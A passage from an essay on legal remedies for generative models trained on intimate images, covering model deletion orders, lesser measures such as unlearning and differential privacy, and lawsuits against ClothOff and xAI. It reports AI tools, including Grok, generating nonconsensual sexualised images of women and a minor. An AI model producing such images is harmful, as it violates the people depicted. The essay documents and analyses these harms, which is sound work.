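Starting with the model's value makes sense for commercial data but works poorly for intimate images. Quist's photograph would be one of the 160 million pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, or about 0.0000006%, and the model would be just as good without it. The first question therefore counts heavily against her, even though the harm to her doesn't depend on how useful her photograph was. In her case, the third question should matter most. Wilf-Townsend allows for this and gives the example of a model trained on someone's private information that nothing can stop users from accessing.

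The difficulty with ordering the deletion of a nudification model is finding a legal basis. Its developer could have trained it entirely on pictures of adults who agreed to this use. The FTC's usual wording, which depends on unlawful data, would then not apply, even though nearly everything people do with the model is abusive. A regulator would have to rely on the harm the tool causes, as the FTC partly did with Rite Aid, or on one of the newer laws against such tools.

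Wilf-Townsend also points out that the defendant in a private lawsuit can pay the plaintiff not to enforce a deletion order. That may be fair when only the plaintiff was harmed, but with a nudification model, one woman's settlement would leave the tool available for use against everyone else. A regulator or a group lawsuit would represent those people better.

### Lesser measures

A judge who considers deletion excessive needs to know the alternatives. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by when a developer has to act. All four researchers worked at Amazon Web Services, which has an interest in alternatives to destroying models, but they are frank about the limits of these options.

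| Method | When the developer has to act | Guarantee | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | After training | Certain | Cost, and the new model may behave differently |
| Unlearning | After training | Statistical | Hard to measure what remains |
| Compartments (sharding) | Before training | Certain | Often less accurate, and slower to run |
| Differential privacy | During training | Statistical | Weaker for groups of related pictures |
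| Dataset emulation | Before training | Certain | The resulting model may be much worse |

Only the first two can help with a model that already exists. A court could impose the other three as conditions on the developer's next model.

Besides being expensive, retraining produces a model that behaves a little differently, which can disrupt software that other companies have built on the old one. Dividing the training data into compartments, with a small model trained on each, avoids much of this disruption. If all the pictures from one website are in one compartment, the developer can delete the model trained on them and leave the others unchanged. This would work for a forum full of leaked nudes if the developer had separated its pictures in advance, but a developer that knew enough to do that should have left them out of the training data.

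Differential privacy limits the influence of each picture, but it protects a widely shared photograph poorly because it counts each copy separately. In its simplest form, including one picture can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses. For k copies, the limit rises to e^(kε). If ε is 0.1, one picture can change a probability by at most about 11%. With 100 copies, the limit is e¹⁰, a factor of about 22,000, which is no real protection. The developer could treat all the copies as one item, but only if it had identified them before training.

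Dataset emulation replaces the real training pictures with synthetic ones that share their general character but are deliberately unlike any particular original. In principle, a developer could train only on invented people, so its model would have no real person's face to learn. Achille and colleagues tested the method on photographs of flowers. A classifier trained on the real photographs was right 96% of the time, compared with only 52% for one trained on the synthetic versions. The researchers do not consider the method ready to replace real data.

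Wilf-Townsend adds an option from intellectual property law, in which the developer pays the plaintiff a fee each time the model produces the protected material. For a nude photograph, this would be grotesque as compensation, since it puts a price on each violation. It makes more sense as a penalty, because a court could set the fee far above any plausible profit and let the developer find the best way to prevent the picture from appearing. The court would still need a reliable count of how often the model produces the picture, which is possible for a hosted service but impossible for open weights on private computers.

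### What victims have asked courts to do

Victims' lawsuits over AI-made intimate images have mostly focused on the pictures and the service. The best-known example is a case against ClothOff, a nudify app. A New Jersey girl was 14 when a classmate used the app on a photo from her social media account, and the fake spread through group chats. According to Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images*, her lawsuit asks the court to order four things:

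- the deletion of all the fake images
- an end to the company's use of them to train AI models
- the removal of the tool from the internet
- financial compensation

The second request covers only future training, like the FTC's order against Amazon, which left existing models alone. If ClothOff had already trained a model on her pictures, it could keep that model and still obey such an order. Taking the tool offline would protect her more, although the operator could start again under another name with the same weights.

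An order to destroy a model does little if nobody can find the people who have it, and TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* reports that even finding the defendants in this case has been difficult. The company is incorporated in the British Virgin Islands, and although the two main app stores have removed the app, people could still use it on the web and through Telegram. Evidence is also hard to get. In Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court*, a lawyer for the girl, who also represents her in an earlier case against the classmate, says that people invoke their right not to incriminate themselves when claims involve child pornography law.

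xAI is much easier to find. Ashley St. Clair sued it in New York on January 15, 2026, over sexually explicit images made by Grok, according to C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026), a notice from her law firm. Eight days later, a South Carolina woman filed a class action in California. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*, explains that she had posted a fully clothed photo of herself on X and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version of her in a revealing bikini.

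The class action plaintiffs partly blame the model's training. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, they claim that xAI, unlike its competitors, did not filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data, and that Grok could not have made the deepfakes if xAI had. This is the argument most likely to lead to an order about weights, because retraining on filtered data would be the natural remedy. But the claim that filtering would have made the deepfakes impossible is too strong. Stable Diffusion 2.0 could still produce nudity after Stability AI filtered its training data, and a model can produce a bikini picture without having seen nudity.

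Other cases involve children. The law firm Lieff Cabraser represents young people who say that someone used Grok to make sexual images of them. One of them alleges that xAI stopped responding when the police were looking for the person responsible. In Pennsylvania, more than a dozen parents and their daughters have sued a private school and several unnamed AI companies over fake images of at least 59 girls, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. The companies are unnamed, which again shows how rarely victims know which model made a picture.

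No court appears to have ordered a company to destroy or retrain a model in any of these cases. The rulings so far concern earlier steps in the litigation. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California let a group of women suing xAI over sexual deepfakes keep their names secret, after finding their fear of retaliation reasonable. Anonymity matters because many victims would not sue if doing so permanently linked their names to the pictures.

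Some copyright owners have asked courts to order the destruction of models. Wilf-Townsend cites a count from early 2024 in which 4 of 16 American copyright complaints over generative AI included this request. The New York Times has made it in its case against OpenAI. US copyright law lets a court order the destruction of articles "by means of which" someone can reproduce unlawful copies, and a model that can reproduce a work plausibly qualifies. If Quist took the 2019 photograph herself, she could make the same request. The court would not have to grant it, and would weigh the hardship to each side much as Wilf-Townsend proposes.

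### Copies outside the developer's control

Suppose Quist wins an order against a developer that has already published its model's weights. The developer deletes its own copy and removes the download page. Court orders generally do not bind people who were not part of the case, so everyone who already has the file can keep using it. Wilf-Townsend notes, for example, that other people hold millions of copies of Meta's Llama language models.

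The copies already downloaded can count for or against deletion. Because of them, the order would do little to protect Quist, which is a reason not to destroy a valuable model. But the developer made the harm worse by publishing the weights, and it seems wrong to let it off for that reason. Wilf-Townsend leaves the answer to the facts of each case and suggests that damages may be more useful. A court could at least award Quist money.

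In the EU, an order can indirectly affect other companies. The EDPB expects a company that uses someone else's model to check appropriately that the developer did not train it unlawfully, including where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. After a public ruling about Quist's photograph, a company that kept using the model could hardly say it did not know. Hobbyists who use the model privately at home have no such duty.

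### Descendants and merged models

Someone can also train a published model further, combine it with another, and publish the result under a new name. Memorized photographs can survive this process, as many did in the hobbyist model RealisticVision 5.1.

The simplest way to merge two models of the same design is to average their weights:

θ = (1 − λ) · θ₁ + λ · θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If the first model has memorized Quist's photograph and λ is 0.3, each merged weight is 70% the first model's value and 30% the other model's. Only testing the merged model can show whether the photograph survives. An order that covered models derived "in whole or in part" from her data would apply however small the first model's share was, as long as the person who did the merging was bound by it.

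An adapter merged into a general model can sometimes be easier to detect. If the man from Quist's cycling club added his adapter BA to the original weights W and published the sum, an investigator with a copy of W could subtract it to recover the adapter, since (W + BA) − W = BA. Any later training or merging would mix other changes into the difference.

CNIL has a tool for tracing these family trees, which it first released as Genmod in November 2025 and updated on August 26, 2026. A user enters the name of an open-weight model and sees its ancestors and descendants. The tool uses public information from Hugging Face, a large site where developers share models and datasets, and updates its data weekly. A search through every generation takes about 20 seconds on average.

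CNIL built the tool partly for cases like Quist's. If a model has memorized someone's data, the tool can list related models that may have retained it. Quist or an authority could then contact their publishers and ask the site to remove the files. The list shows only how the models are related, so someone would still have to test each descendant with her name or the old caption, and every test that found the photograph would generate it again.

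Because of its source, the tool will also probably miss models that people share only on other sites, pass on privately, or upload without naming the parent model. People who make models for abuse have good reason not to name the parent. The tool shows where a model went but doesn't give anyone the power to delete it.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how little withdrawal achieves. In August 2024 the company Runway removed the model from its page on Hugging Face, which had been the main place to download it. Other people had kept copies, and a mirror soon appeared on the same site. Developers whose software fetched the model from Runway's page only had to change the address. The many models built from it were unaffected.

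A site can remove the copies it hosts, and this is worthwhile because most people download a model from wherever is easiest. But nobody can remove the copies on private computers. If 100,000 people had downloaded a model and 99% deleted it when asked, 1,000 copies would remain, and anyone who kept one could upload it again.
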